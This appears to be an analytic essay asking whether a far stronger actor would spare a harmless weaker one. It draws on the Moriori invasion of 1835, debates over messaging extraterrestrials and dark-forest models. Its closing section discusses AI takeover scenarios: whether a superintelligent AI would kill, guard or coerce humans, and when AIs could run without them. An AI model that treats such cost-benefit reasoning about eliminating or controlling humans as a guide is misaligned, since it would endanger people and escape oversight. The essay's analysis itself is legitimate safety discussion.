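Near the beginning of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), a novel about a Martian invasion of England, the narrator repeats the claim that European immigrants wiped out the Tasmanians within fifty years. He asks whether humans are "such apostles of mercy as to complain" if Martians fight in the same spirit. He also counts the Tasmanians among the "inferior races", so he shares some of the colonists' assumptions even as he condemns what they did.

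Wells's *The War of the Worlds* is an early use of colonial history to make readers imagine themselves as the weaker side, as later writers on extraterrestrials have also done. The Martians invade because their own planet is cooling and they want a warmer one, not because they fear humans. They also feed on human blood. The British army does them little lasting harm, but bacteria eventually kill them because they have no resistance to Earth's diseases.

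## The Moriori, 1835: harmlessness gave no protection

In 1835, about 900 Māori from New Zealand invaded the Chatham Islands, whose inhabitants, the Moriori, had outlawed killing centuries earlier. The Moriori were no danger to the invaders and decided not to fight, unlike the Aboriginal Tasmanians, whose resistance gave the colonists something to fear. The invaders killed or enslaved the Moriori anyway.

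### A law against killing

The Chatham Islands lie about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand's South Island. The Moriori, a Polynesian people who share ancestry with Māori, call the main island Rēkohu. New Zealand's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021*, which includes a history agreed by Moriori and the government, dates their arrival to between 1000 and 1400. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's online encyclopedia, an ancestor called Nunuku-whenua saw bloody fighting between the first settlers and later arrivals, and banned murder and cannibalism forever. By 1835 this ban, known as Nunuku's Law, had lasted for 24 generations.

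In 1791 a British ship blown off course became the first European vessel to reach the islands. After a misunderstanding, a Moriori man named Tamakaroro was shot while defending his fishing nets. The elders decided their own people were partly to blame. According to Te Ara's *The British*, they devised a ritual for greeting visitors in response.

At least 2,000 Moriori lived on the islands before Europeans came. Sealers and whalers then brought diseases. In 1862 Moriori elders listed everyone they could remember who had been alive in 1835, 1,663 people in all. The list left out many children whose names the elders had forgotten.

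### Why the invaders chose the Chathams

The invaders belonged mainly to two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, from Taranaki in New Zealand's North Island. From about 1818, war parties from further north raided Taranaki with muskets bought from Europeans. Many people fled south in the 1820s and early 1830s, took land from others, and quarrelled with their fellow migrants. In 1834 they fought a war against former allies, with heavy losses on both sides. The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims*, drawn up with the invaders' descendants, says that Ngāti Mutunga leaders met in Wellington Harbour in 1835 and chose the Chathams as the best hope for their people's survival and security.

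Percy Smith's *History and traditions of the Maoris of the West Coast* says the tribes had collected canoes and were almost ready to invade the South Island when one of their people came home from a whaling voyage and told them about the Chathams. They changed their plan because the "unwarlike" Moriori looked much easier to conquer than the South Island's Ngāi Tahu, who were quickly acquiring guns.

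Smith is unreliable on Moriori tradition, but other accounts agree with him here. The Act says the invaders came "believing Moriori would offer little resistance". Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* says those who proposed the move had heard that the islands had plentiful food and people who wouldn't fight.

So the invaders correctly judged the Moriori harmless and chose to invade them partly for that reason. In the removal test, *c* is the difficulty of getting rid of a people. Guns had raised it for Ngāi Tahu, while Nunuku's Law kept it low for the Moriori.

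The invaders travelled on the *Rodney*, a European trading ship that they seized or chartered, depending on the account. About 500 people sailed in mid-November 1835, and about 400 more arrived on 5 December. They brought pigs, 70 tons of seed potatoes, 40 muskets and a cannon. Some chiefs had claimed particular resources on the islands before they left Wellington.

### The council at Te Awapātiki

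The first shipload arrived sick after an overcrowded voyage without enough food or water, and the Moriori nursed them back to health. The newcomers soon began to walk across the islands, which was a way of taking possession under their custom of *takahi*. One source quoted in the deed says the chief Pōmare gave the islanders goods worth £500, including muskets, as compensation for land that he and his tribe "intended to take possession of". If he did give them muskets, he can't have been very afraid of them.

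A thousand Moriori men met at Te Awapātiki, on the east coast, to decide what to do. The younger men wanted to expel the newcomers, and pointed out that the Moriori outnumbered them two to one. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, replied that Nunuku's Law was a sacred covenant they could not break, and their view prevailed.

The Moriori leader Māui Solomon writes that his ancestors had offered the newcomers peace, food and shelter (Solomon 2019, in *Moriori*). The invaders may never have heard the council's decision, because according to the Act they attacked as people returned to their villages. But Moriori had already fed them and cared for them while they recovered.

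The invaders killed about 300 people, roughly a sixth of the population. The elders' list marks 226 people as killed, 118 men and 108 women. It leaves out children who had been forgotten, which may explain part of the difference. Rakataau, one of the invaders, later told a court, "We caught all the people, not one escaped". He said they had killed those who ran away, and he didn't know of any Moriori killing any of the invaders.

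### Slavery and the land court

Most of the deaths came later. moriori.co.nz's *1862 Moriori Petition* (2018) gives the totals from the elders' list: 226 people (about 14 percent) were killed directly, 1,336 (80 percent) died afterwards, and only 101 survived. Their captors killed some of the 1,336, and European diseases killed others. Moriori also recorded many deaths from *kongenge*, a deep despair.

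The invaders wanted labour as well as land. When about 40 Ngāti Mutunga moved to the uninhabited Auckland Islands in 1842, they took 25 slaves with them. They told a visiting official that they wanted a country where they could "live free from any kind of subjection". Hirawanu Tapu, whom the invaders had enslaved when he was about 11, wrote in 1862 that they traded Moriori for seeds or pork.

Verdon reported in the New Zealand Herald on the 2001 findings of the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims against the New Zealand state and the British government before it. The tribunal found that the captors imposed "extreme labour" and forbade Moriori to marry or have children, and a ban on having children would end a people within a lifetime even if nobody killed them.

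Britain annexed the islands in 1842. The Crown has since admitted that it knew then that Moriori were enslaved, but it sent no official until 1855, and a magistrate announced the end of slavery only in 1863. Britain had no reason to fear the Moriori and was much further ahead of them than Ngāti Mutunga were. It mostly left the islands alone, but this did little to help the Moriori, who remained enslaved by a less powerful group for two more decades.

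In 1870 the Native Land Court, which decided who owned Māori land, came to the islands. Just under 100 Moriori were living there, but only about 20 Māori, because most of the invaders and their families had gone back to Taranaki two years earlier. Some of those who had left returned for the hearing. The Moriori based their claim on their ancestors' long occupation and their obedience to the law of peace, while Ngāti Mutunga claimed the land by conquest.

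The court awarded Ngāti Mutunga more than 97 percent of the land. It gave great weight to conquests before 1840, the year Britain took control of New Zealand, if the conquerors had stayed on the land. Moriori custom did not recognise conquest as a source of land rights, but the court applied Māori custom. Boast (2010), in *Contextualising the Decisions of the Native Land Court*, cites the historian Michael King's view that the Moriori hurt their own case by describing what they had suffered, because their account helped prove that Ngāti Mutunga had conquered them.

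Boast, who gave evidence for Ngāti Mutunga at the tribunal, also explains why they held on to the islands so firmly. The Crown had confiscated land in Taranaki, and another court had rejected their claims there under the same 1840 rule because they had left for the Chathams. The decision was still a great injustice to the Moriori, as Boast accepts.

### Did the invaders fear the council?

The deed suggests another reading of the killings, in which the newcomers saw a threat and struck first. It says they heard about the meeting at Te Awapātiki and "moved to immediately secure complete control" of the island. An online encyclopedia article, *Chatham Islands*, says more plainly that they saw the meeting as a precursor to war. That would have been a natural mistake, because they had spent a generation among people who might well gather a thousand men to attack, and they had their children with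 them.

The 1870 testimony gives this reading little support. Rakataau described a meeting in Wellington, before anyone had sailed, at which "We agreed that we should come and take this land". Asked how his people had treated the Moriori, he said, "We made slaves of them from the first". The court's Māori assessor asked whether the Moriori had wanted to send the invaders away or take back the land. Rakataau said they had not, until recently. He defended the killings as customary, not as self-defence.

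But he was speaking 35 years after the invasion, to a court that rewarded conquest, so he had a reason to describe the conquest as deliberate and complete. Admitting fear would not have defeated his claim, but it would not have helped it either. The record is also an English summary of evidence that witnesses probably gave in Māori, and nobody knows how accurate the translation is.

The invaders' actions before the council are better evidence. They chose the Chathams partly because the Moriori wouldn't fight, claimed resources in advance, and brought enough seed potatoes to settle permanently. Fear of the council may explain when the killing started and perhaps how many people died, but it can't explain an invasion already under way. It explains even less about the slavery, which continued for nearly three decades after the Moriori had shown they would not resist.

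If the invaders were afraid, they had helped create the danger, much as the colonists had in Tasmania. The Moriori called the council because strangers were taking their land.

### How far the case reaches

The capability gap in the Chathams was modest. Both peoples were Polynesian, and the invaders were outnumbered and had 40 muskets among about 900 people. Their main advantages were probably their experience of war and their willingness to fight. The Moriori were harmless by choice, whereas the capability-gap argument is about people who *couldn't* do harm if they tried. We therefore can't infer from this case how an actor that is very far ahead would behave.

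The case does test the inference from "no threat" to "no harm", and the inference fails. The Moriori posed almost no danger to the invaders, so *pL* was close to zero. But the invaders still wanted the land, food and labour badly, and neither the difficulty of taking these nor the value they placed on Moriori lives was enough to stop them.

The case is a poor guide to how much an actor with a huge technological lead would want. The invaders were refugees who had lost their homes and wanted land that nobody would drive them from, while such an actor might want nothing the Moriori had. A defender of the argument could fairly point this out, but the reply depends on what the stronger actor needs, and it works equally well whether or not the weaker people are harmless.

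Fear played a part in the invasion, but as on Great Nicobar, it was fear of rivals (other Māori) rather than of the people who lived there.

The younger Moriori men may have been right that they could win a fight, particularly before the second shipload landed. The Aboriginal Tasmanians fought well and still lost, but they faced a colony that kept receiving new settlers. The invaders of the Chathams had no such reinforcements, and Ngāi Tahu's guns had already deterred them from one invasion. The elders' decision not to fight doesn't mean they misunderstood the danger, because they thought that breaking the covenant would be worse.

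### Diamond's natural experiment

Many people outside New Zealand know the story from Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), which asks why some societies became powerful enough to conquer others. Diamond had already used similar history to warn against contacting extraterrestrials. In a passage quoted by the blogger danvk (2009), he calls Moriori and Māori history a "small-scale natural experiment", in which two groups with the same ancestors settled in different environments. The Chathams were too cold for tropical Polynesian crops, so the Moriori lived by hunting and gathering, in a small population with simple tools. Much of the North Island suited farming, which supported more people, specialised craftsmen and frequent wars, and the Māori won when the two groups met again.

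The comparison is useful because it rules out innate differences in ability, but it omits much of what explains the invasion. danvk objects that British involvement spoils the experiment. A blog is weak evidence, but Boast quotes the archaeologist Atholl Anderson making a similar point, that European technology and geographical knowledge helped drive this wave of Polynesian settlement. The invaders came on a European ship, carried European muskets, and had learned about the islands through European whaling. Muskets had also made the wars they were fleeing much deadlier. Without Europeans, Māori might have had the same advantages from farming over the Moriori for centuries and never invaded.

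Diamond's experiment is about how one society gets ahead of another. How the stronger society then treats the weaker is a separate question, which a single pair of peoples can't settle. The same Māori tribes considered attacking Ngāi Tahu and decided against it, though their own ancestry and environment hadn't changed.

### The myth that the Moriori died out

An older story did the Moriori more damage by claiming that they were an inferior race who had lived in New Zealand before the Māori drove them out to the Chathams. The *School Journal*, published for New Zealand schools, taught this to children in 1916 and again in 1946. The story has no scientific basis. Wheeler (2016), in *Portrayals of the Moriori People*, reports King's view that it caught on because it was heroic and appealed to Europeans. Wheeler thinks King overlooked some earlier writers who were fairer to the Moriori, but most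 schoolchildren would have learned the *School Journal* version.

The Moriori survived, although many people thought they had died out when Tommy Solomon, often described as the last "full-blooded" Moriori, died in 1933. Others had made the same mistake about the Aboriginal Tasmanians after Truganini's death. Solomon and other Moriori had descendants, some of whom grew up without knowing they were Moriori because stigma had kept their families quiet. Writers who use the Moriori as a parable about what happens to the weak can easily repeat the mistake of treating them as extinct, because extinction makes the parable neater.

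Descendants began rebuilding their identity in the late 1970s. In 2005 they opened a meeting place on Rēkohu, with the names of the dead on its central post. By the time they settled with the Crown, 872 adults and 860 children had registered with the Moriori trust, according to the New Zealand Government. Moriori signed the settlement in February 2020, and Parliament passed it into law in November 2021. The settlement included NZ$18 million, the return of land, and an apology for the Crown's failure to end slavery and for the stories in the *School Journal*. RNZ's *Treaty of Waitangi settlement for Moriori completed as bill passes final reading* quotes Māui Solomon, the chief negotiator and Tommy Solomon's grandson, as saying it had taken 159 years, a count that starts with the petition of 1862.

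Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri, the invaders' descendants on the islands, had challenged the bill's account of history, but a parliamentary committee kept it, according to the report on the New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*. They have their own grievances against the Crown, which annexed the islands without consulting them. Early in 2026 a Moriori trust asked the Court of Appeal to rule on whether the Crown could lawfully give Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri redress that conflicts with Moriori rights. The judges reserved their decision, National Indigenous Times' *Tribe accuses New Zealand crown of bias over Indigenous land claims* reported. Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri signed their own settlement on 17 August, according to the New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement* (2026). It still needed legislation, and the Crown was still negotiating over what the two peoples would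 share, including the bed of the large lagoon on Rēkohu.

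## Contact with extraterrestrials: the largest imagined gap

The invaders of the Chathams had 40 muskets and more experience of war than the Moriori. Visitors from another star would probably have a much larger lead over us, of thousands or millions of years. Humans have had radio for little more than a century, and it would be a strange coincidence if our neighbours had invented it in the same century. A society that started much later than ours couldn't reach us. *MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) cites an estimate that rocky planets in our galaxy are typically 1.8 billion years older than Earth.

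Nobody has detected an extraterrestrial society, so nobody knows how one would behave. But since the 1970s astronomers and others have argued about whether it is safe to send messages to the stars. They have had to ask what a vastly stronger actor would want from a weaker one, and so have worked through much of the capability-gap argument.

### The quarrel over sending messages

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is mostly listening, but in 1974 astronomers sent a message from the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico. Martin Ryle, a Nobel Prize-winning radio astronomer, feared that extraterrestrials would attack us, according to *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011). *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* reports that he publicly proposed a ban on all such messages. That work defends messaging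 extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) and calls this kind of worry "METI-phobia".

Jared Diamond based a similar warning on history. In a passage quoted by Baum and colleagues, he wrote that extraterrestrials might "kill, infect, dissect, conquer, displace or enslave us", since humans have done all of this to unfamiliar people and apes. In a 2010 television series, Stephen Hawking compared a visit from aliens to Columbus's arrival in America, which went badly for Native Americans. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* (2011) supported Hawking's view and called for a moratorium on sending messages until there is international consensus.

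People who want to transmit reply that Earth has already revealed itself, because anyone within 50 light years could in principle be watching our old television programmes. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) weakens this argument by pointing out that a powerful, deliberate signal is far easier to detect than stray television. Those who want to transmit also argue that if every civilisation only listens, nobody will ever hear anything.

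*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) defines the value of sending a message to extraterrestrials as the chance that someone detects it, times the average value to humanity of the resulting contact, minus the cost of transmitting. Nobody knows whether that average value is positive or negative, so nobody can say whether a more powerful transmitter would be better or worse. People mostly rely on what they already believed about aliens.

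### Why a far-ahead society might want nothing from us

Optimists have a decent argument that extraterrestrials wouldn't need our resources. A ship that travels between stars has to recycle almost everything on board, so its builders could do the same at home and live comfortably without raiding anyone. They would have machines for labour and could synthesise food. Korhonen suggests that if they did come here for raw materials, asteroids and gas giants might suit them better than an inhabited planet.

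Korhonen also argues that killing a species that can't harm you "would not improve the invader's security at all". This is the capability-gap argument, though he excludes accidents, carelessness and attacks out of xenophobia or ideology. In terms of the removal test, he gives reasons to think that *pL*, the expected loss from leaving us alone, and *R*, the value of our resources, are both close to zero.

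But people take many things they don't need. Shklovskii and Sagan, in a 1966 book that Baum and colleagues quote, repeat the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's remark that we keep sea lions in captivity partly because they can balance a ball on their noses. Humans might have some similar talent without knowing it. Aliens might also want converts or customers. If taking us requires almost no effort, even a tiny *R* is enough.

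### Selfish aliens, universalist aliens and accidents

Baum and colleagues classify the possible outcomes of contact as beneficial, neutral or harmful. Contact could be beneficial if we merely learned that somebody else exists, if helpful aliens told us how to avoid a catastrophe, or if we somehow beat off an invasion, as in Wells's novel. It could be neutral if the aliens stayed invisible or were a mild nuisance. The harmful class has the most scenarios, but they warn that this doesn't make harm likely, and they don't assign a probability to any scenario.

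They then separate deliberate harm from accidents, and divide deliberate harm according to the aliens' ethics. A selfish civilisation values only its own lives and welfare, and might eat us, enslave us or take the planet. A universalist civilisation values something such as life or happiness equally wherever it occurs.

Even universalist aliens might threaten us if they calculated that Earth could support more life, or happier life, without humans. *R* could then exceed *V*, the value they placed on our survival, even if *V* were high, because *R* would include all the lives they could create with our planet. So the argument requires the strong actor to value *these* people, not just people (or minds) in general.

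Universalists might also attack to protect others. Baum and colleagues point out that our technological inferiority may be temporary. Aliens who watched humans spread across the Earth and destroy other species might expect us to do the same across the galaxy, and they might act early because a spreading civilisation gets harder to destroy. They could detect our expansion from far away through the greenhouse gases in our atmosphere. Arthur, in Tasmania, was also safe himself and acted to protect people who weren't.

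Extraterrestrials could also harm us by accident. Visitors could bring a disease, although germs that evolved in alien bodies might be unable to infect humans. They could introduce an invasive species or crush us during an unrelated manoeuvre. A benevolent civilisation could lose control of probes that copy themselves from star to star, or of an AI, which would probably destroy humanity while pursuing its own objective. Even a friendly exchange of information could demoralise human society until it fell apart.

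*"First in, last out" solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) treats incidental harm as the normal result of contact. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no aliens when the galaxy has had so much time to produce them. The paper proposes that the first civilisation to travel between stars wipes out its competitors as it expands, most likely without noticing them, the way a construction crew destroys an anthill. Careful individuals wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because their self-copying probes might not be careful.

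There is some evidence against the most aggressive expanders, because we would probably have seen signs of a civilisation stripping star systems across the galaxy. Baum and colleagues suggest that endless exponential growth may be impossible on that scale, in which case we would mostly meet slower-growing, more sustainable societies. But a sustainable society could still be expanding as fast as its resources allow, and we could be in its way.

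### The dark forest

*The Dark Forest* (2008), a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, offers a reason for attacking the weak that requires neither greed nor malice. When two civilisations notice each other, neither can verify whether the other is peaceful, and a peaceful one can't be sure that the other believes it is peaceful. Talking hardly helps, because a question and its answer may take centuries to travel between them.

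This argument depends on the chance that the weaker side will not stay weak. Technology can advance suddenly, so a society that looks primitive today may be the stronger one by the time anybody reaches it. On this reasoning, the safe course is to destroy any civilisation you find and to keep quiet yourself. The galaxy would then seem empty because every surviving civilisation is hiding, like hunters in a dark forest.

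The stronger side here is carrying out a preventive attack, which the political scientist Jack Levy distinguishes from pre-emption. Those who pre-empt don't want a war but feel they have no choice, while those who attack preventively want a war soon, to avoid the risk of a war on worse terms later. So the victim's weakness, which was supposed to make it safe, gives the attacker a reason to attack soon.

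In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) reviews several formal versions of Liu's argument. In one, by Kuusela and Roy (2024), a strong civilisation may attack another if it expects the other to surpass it and is unsure of the other's intentions. Their model assumes that all civilisations know where the others are and that attacks arrive instantly, which removes two of the main difficulties of interstellar war.

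Very advanced travellers might be especially vulnerable. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes ships travelling so close to the speed of light that less than an hour passes on board for each year elsewhere. A dangerous rival could emerge within what the crew experience as a few days, so the crew would have a strong motive to hide or strike first, however far ahead they were when they set out.

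### War because the other side is rising

International relations scholars explain why a strong state attacks a rising one with the kind of bargaining model that Goldstein applied to humans and AI. In this model, both sides would do better with a peaceful deal but may not trust each other to keep it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed how a shift in power can create that distrust.

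A state that will be stronger next year can promise to keep its demands modest, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. Its declining rival knows this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. In Fearon's version, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" when its rival has more bargaining power, even if it doesn't fear a future attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for this. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one prefers war when

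**Δ(1 − d) > d**

where *Δ* is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that fighting would destroy. If war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, *Δ* has to be above 25 percentage points. If war would destroy only 1 percent, a shift of just over one point is enough. A wide capability gap usually makes war cheap for the stronger side, so it lowers the threshold.

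It also keeps *Δ* close to zero for a long time. A people that goes from spears to muskets has hardly improved its odds against a fleet from another star. The danger comes later, when further progress starts to change who would win. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2017) found that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war, sometimes only after a delay. A strong actor could therefore leave a people alone for centuries and then attack, even though neither side's character had changed.

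Liu's civilisations can't read each other's intentions, whereas Fearon's states understand each other perfectly but still can't make a binding promise. Fearon's states also have something to bargain over, such as land or influence. Two civilisations a hundred light years apart may have nothing to bargain over, in which case they would have only an attack to fear.

A rising power can sometimes make itself less alarming. Fearon observes that it may gain by limiting its new strength, and Baum and colleagues similarly advise humanity not to look like a rapidly expanding civilisation. Growth alone doesn't always frighten a leading power. According to Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Japan and West Germany grew quickly in the 1980s, but the United States never saw them as security threats because they had decided against building powerful militaries. In space,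 growth is harder to separate from military power. By Korhonen's figures, one tonne of spacecraft at a tenth of the speed of light carries about twice the energy of the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded, so anyone who can send such a probe can also destroy cities.

### How long a lead lasts

A lead can be huge and still not last very long. Take a side that is 1,000 times weaker than its neighbour, where "weaker" stands for some single measure of power, and let it grow by 3 percent a year while the neighbour grows by 1 percent. It draws level after *t* years, where

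**t = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(1.03 ÷ 1.01) ≈ 350**

If the weaker side grows by 10 percent a year instead, it needs only about 80 years.

If the two sides are 100 light years apart, a fleet travelling at a tenth of light speed takes 1,000 years to arrive. In the slower case, the less advanced side catches up about 650 years before the fleet arrives, and in the faster case more than 900 years before. The attackers also see the other planet as it was a century ago, because its light takes that long to reach them. To arrive before the gap closes in the slower case, they would need to travel at roughly 40 percent of light speed. In the faster case they can't arrive in time at any speed, because the gap closes before the light that would reveal it reaches them.

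These growth rates can't continue for such long periods. At 3 percent a year, anything becomes about seven trillion times larger in a millennium. Korhonen assumes that technology runs into practical limits, but limits could also help the weaker side catch up if the leader reaches them first and stops advancing. A leader keeps its lead by growing at least as fast as everyone behind it. If both sides grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays at 1,000.

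The strong actor can't know which of these will happen, so it has a reason to keep assessing the weaker group even if that group can't endanger it now. The assessment would also be difficult. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees the sails of pleasure boats at a modern seaside resort and wrongly concludes that his war galleon has nothing to fear. Even if the galaxy held a million evenly spread civilisations, the average distance between them would be about 200 light years, and an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived.

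### Reasons to hold fire

Korhonen thinks all this should discourage an attack. To get away with one, the attacker has to identify every important target, hit them, destroy the victim's ability to retaliate for good, and have no dangerous witnesses. If it is 95 percent sure of each, the chance of punishment is

**1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19**

and at 90 percent it is 0.34. American and Soviet leaders held back from attacking each other partly because they might lose a few cities. The multiplication treats the four as independent, and Korhonen picked the percentages for illustration, so the result shows only how quickly small doubts add up.

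Survivors are a problem for the attacker because they can multiply. At 1 percent annual growth, 5,000 survivors would become seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen says a little over 700 years, which would require 2 percent growth.) Either period is short for an attacker that wanted permanent safety.

Korhonen argues that an attacker gains no security by attacking victims who can never hurt it, and should worry about retaliation from those who can. A preventive attack could avoid both problems, because victims who are harmless today may be dangerous in 300 years, and if the attacker left nobody alive, nobody could retaliate. Korhonen replies that no attacker could be sure of killing everyone across interstellar distances, and that a truly ancient and hostile civilisation would have posted automated sentinels in every star system long ago. Human survival is evidence against such sentinels,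 though only a species that had survived could observe this.

Unseen third parties also matter in Dam's analysis. Striking first looks best against a neighbour known to attack at every opportunity. Without third parties, a civilisation that strikes such a neighbour can expect to survive for 2.63 of three rounds, against 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen third party might punish the striker, or help a civilisation that held back. Once the chance that some unseen party acts exceeds about 44.5 percent, some beliefs about what it would do make striking the worse choice. With 200 more rounds after the first, this threshold falls to 3.9 percent, provided that a helper can give nearly perfect protection. The same uncertainty about third parties also undermines a confident case for peace, so Dam doesn't conclude that civilisations should refrain from attacking.

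Watching is another alternative to attacking. A probe hidden among the asteroids could report on Earth for centuries while using few of its makers' resources, and they could still attack later if they had to. This is a good reason to wait, but a probe's reports take as long to reach home as any other message. Waiting is probably safe only if the probe can attack by itself, and then the survival of the people it watches depends on its instructions.

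The last objection is that aggressive civilisations may destroy themselves, so the old ones may be those that learned restraint. Baum and colleagues find this plausible. But in *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture*, Gato-Rivera sees no evidence that ethics improves along with technology, and asks how much damage aggressive civilisations would do to others before they destroyed themselves. *First in, last out* recounts a suggestion by Carl Sagan and William Newman, in a reply to the physicist Frank Tipler, that a civilisation that limits its own growth might still try to destroy any that doesn't.

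### Earth as a wildlife reserve

In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed that aliens know about us and deliberately leave us alone, as people do with animals in a wildlife reserve. This "zoo hypothesis" would explain why we have seen no sign of them. They might show themselves once we reached some milestone, such as a serious attempt to send messages or a sustainable way of life.

This is close to India's policy on North Sentinel, but with a patrol that the islanders can't see. Gato-Rivera prefers to compare us to mountain gorillas, who live in a protected reserve without knowing about countries or borders. She thinks peaceful aliens would try to integrate us only if the gap were fairly small. If it were enormous, peaceful aliens would treat us as a protected species, while aggressive ones would do whatever suited them. It seems right that a wide gap would lead only kind actors to leave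 the weak alone.

She also conjectures that advanced civilisations camouflage their planets for security. If so, even societies that have nothing to fear from us fear one another, and we have seen on Great Nicobar and the Chathams that such rivalries can hurt a harmless third party.

The zoo hypothesis, however, requires everyone who can reach Earth to obey the no-contact rule, including dissenting factions within each civilisation. Peru can't get its own loggers to obey a similar rule about uncontacted tribes. A single strong power might enforce the rule around Earth. The hypothesis is also very hard to test, because a perfectly run reserve would look the same from inside as an empty galaxy.

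### Reasoning from colonial history

On 12 October 1992, the 500th anniversary of Columbus's landing, NASA launched its first search for alien signals. Charbonneau's *Imaginative Cosmos* describes how astronomers both embraced the comparison with the age of exploration and felt uneasy about it. Their unease was reasonable, and Hawking later used Columbus's voyage as a warning about alien contact.

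Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist who contributed a chapter on deciphering messages to NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015), has criticised attempts to infer what aliens would do from what colonists did. Columbus's crew and the settlers of Tasmania were the same species as their victims, wanted the same land and food, and caught the same diseases, but none of this need be true of aliens. According to the NASA volume, a group of historians and other scholars who advised the agency recommended treating such analogies as "rough guides" rather than predictions. They also preferred cases in which ideas passed between cultures over cases in which people met. The exchange of ideas is closer to receiving a radio message that takes a century to arrive.

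Other scholars object to calling civilisations "advanced". A working group described in The Conversation's *First contact with aliens could end in colonization and genocide* recalled that Europeans ranked the peoples of the Americas as less advanced because they thought those peoples had no writing, and that this ranking helped to justify forcing them into servitude. This is a fair warning about ranking whole societies, and a reason to distrust any single figure such as "1,000 times weaker". It doesn't refute the narrower claim that only one side can reach the other's planet.

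Colonial history is still a good answer to anyone who assumes that contact must be friendly. Diamond's list of what humans did to strangers proves that intelligent beings with better ships can behave terribly. We can't infer from it how often they do, because every case on the list involves the same species.

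## Superintelligent AI: would humans still count as a threat?

A superintelligence would start out on human-made chips in data centres that people own, and it would pull ahead of us while on the same planet. Whether it had anything to fear from humans would depend on how far ahead it was. The capability-gap argument is most convincing for an AI that humans can no longer stop.

### A trillionth of its resources

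In 2023 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made perhaps the strongest case that such an AI could stop worrying about humans. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans well under one in a billion by spending "much less than 1 in a trillion of its resources". He was commenting on *But why would the AI kill us*, a post by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

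By Christiano's reckoning, a trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year, which wouldn't pay for guarding eight billion people. But he has a much richer civilisation in mind. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion trillion watts. A trillionth of that is nearly 20 times all the energy people use today, or some 46,000 watts for every human alive, and a human body runs on about 100. So a trillionth looks like enough for an AI that has captured most of the Sun's output, but far too little for one that has just taken over our power stations.

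Soares thinks humans would still be a threat to a superintelligent AI because they could build a second one. He thinks killing everyone would probably be easier for the AI than protecting all of its infrastructure from whatever humans built next. In a footnote he compares killing with surveillance, which would have to catch every attempt to build a competitor while people did their best to evade it.

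Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, answered the footnote in the same discussion. He wrote that the AI society could give every human several superintelligent police, using resources that aren't large compared with those needed to keep the human alive. The police would be more copies of the AIs and robots already working everywhere else, which Shulman takes to be impregnable. They could also help run the place where the humans lived. If each guard used as much energy as a human body, one guard per person would take about 4 percent of the energy people use today, but only about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output.

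### Watching or killing

Shulman's proposal adds an option to the removal test, which is to guard the weaker group. Call the cost of guarding *m*, including any risk that remains. An AI that leaves humans alive then never has to bear more than the smaller of *pL* (the expected loss from ignoring them) and *m*, so removal pays only if

**min(pL, m) + R > c + V**

where *R*, *V* and the removal cost *c* are as before. Soares assumes that *m* is well above *c*. Shulman assumes that *m* is close to zero.

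Shulman seems right about an AI that already runs the whole economy. Building a superintelligence takes chips and electricity, and the AI would control both. Other AIs would probably be a bigger threat to it, since they would be much better than humans at building a rival. Soares's worry makes more sense just after the AI has pulled ahead, when people still run the chip factories and the AI has no police force. But killing everyone would be difficult at that point, so *c* wouldn't be low either.

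Guarding humans also leaves some risk that killing them would remove. If "serious trouble" meant losing everything, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would be an expected loss of a billionth of the AI's resources, a thousand times the trillionth it used for guarding. Christiano puts the chance at "much less" than one in a billion, and the AI could lower it by using more resources. But an AI that placed no value on human survival might still prefer to eliminate the risk. Christiano thinks the amounts are so small that even a slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh them.

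Shulman's answer abandons part of the capability-gap argument, because an actor that posts several guards beside every human is still assessing humans as a threat, even if it can do so easily. India doesn't need to station anyone on North Sentinel to check for a military threat from the Sentinelese. Humans who knew how to make a superintelligence would need much closer watching, so they might survive but not be left alone.

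### An AI that still needs people

AI systems cannot disregard humans until they can run their own power stations and chip factories. Ajeya Cotra, who works on forecasting AI takeover (misaligned AI systems gaining effectively all power over the human world), described a milestone for this in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. AIs would reach it when they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

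To survive and grow without humans, AIs would have to operate robots that repaired the power grid and the buildings that housed their chips. They could grow for a while by making their software more efficient, but after that they would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Cotra wrote that AIs clearly couldn't do this yet. An AI that killed everyone before it could do this would also destroy itself.

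This dependence protects humans better from extinction than from conquest. Cotra points out that AIs could control the world securely while people still did essential physical work for them, which the AIs might get through deception or coercion. The Moriori's captors depended on Moriori labour for nearly three decades and treated them terribly.

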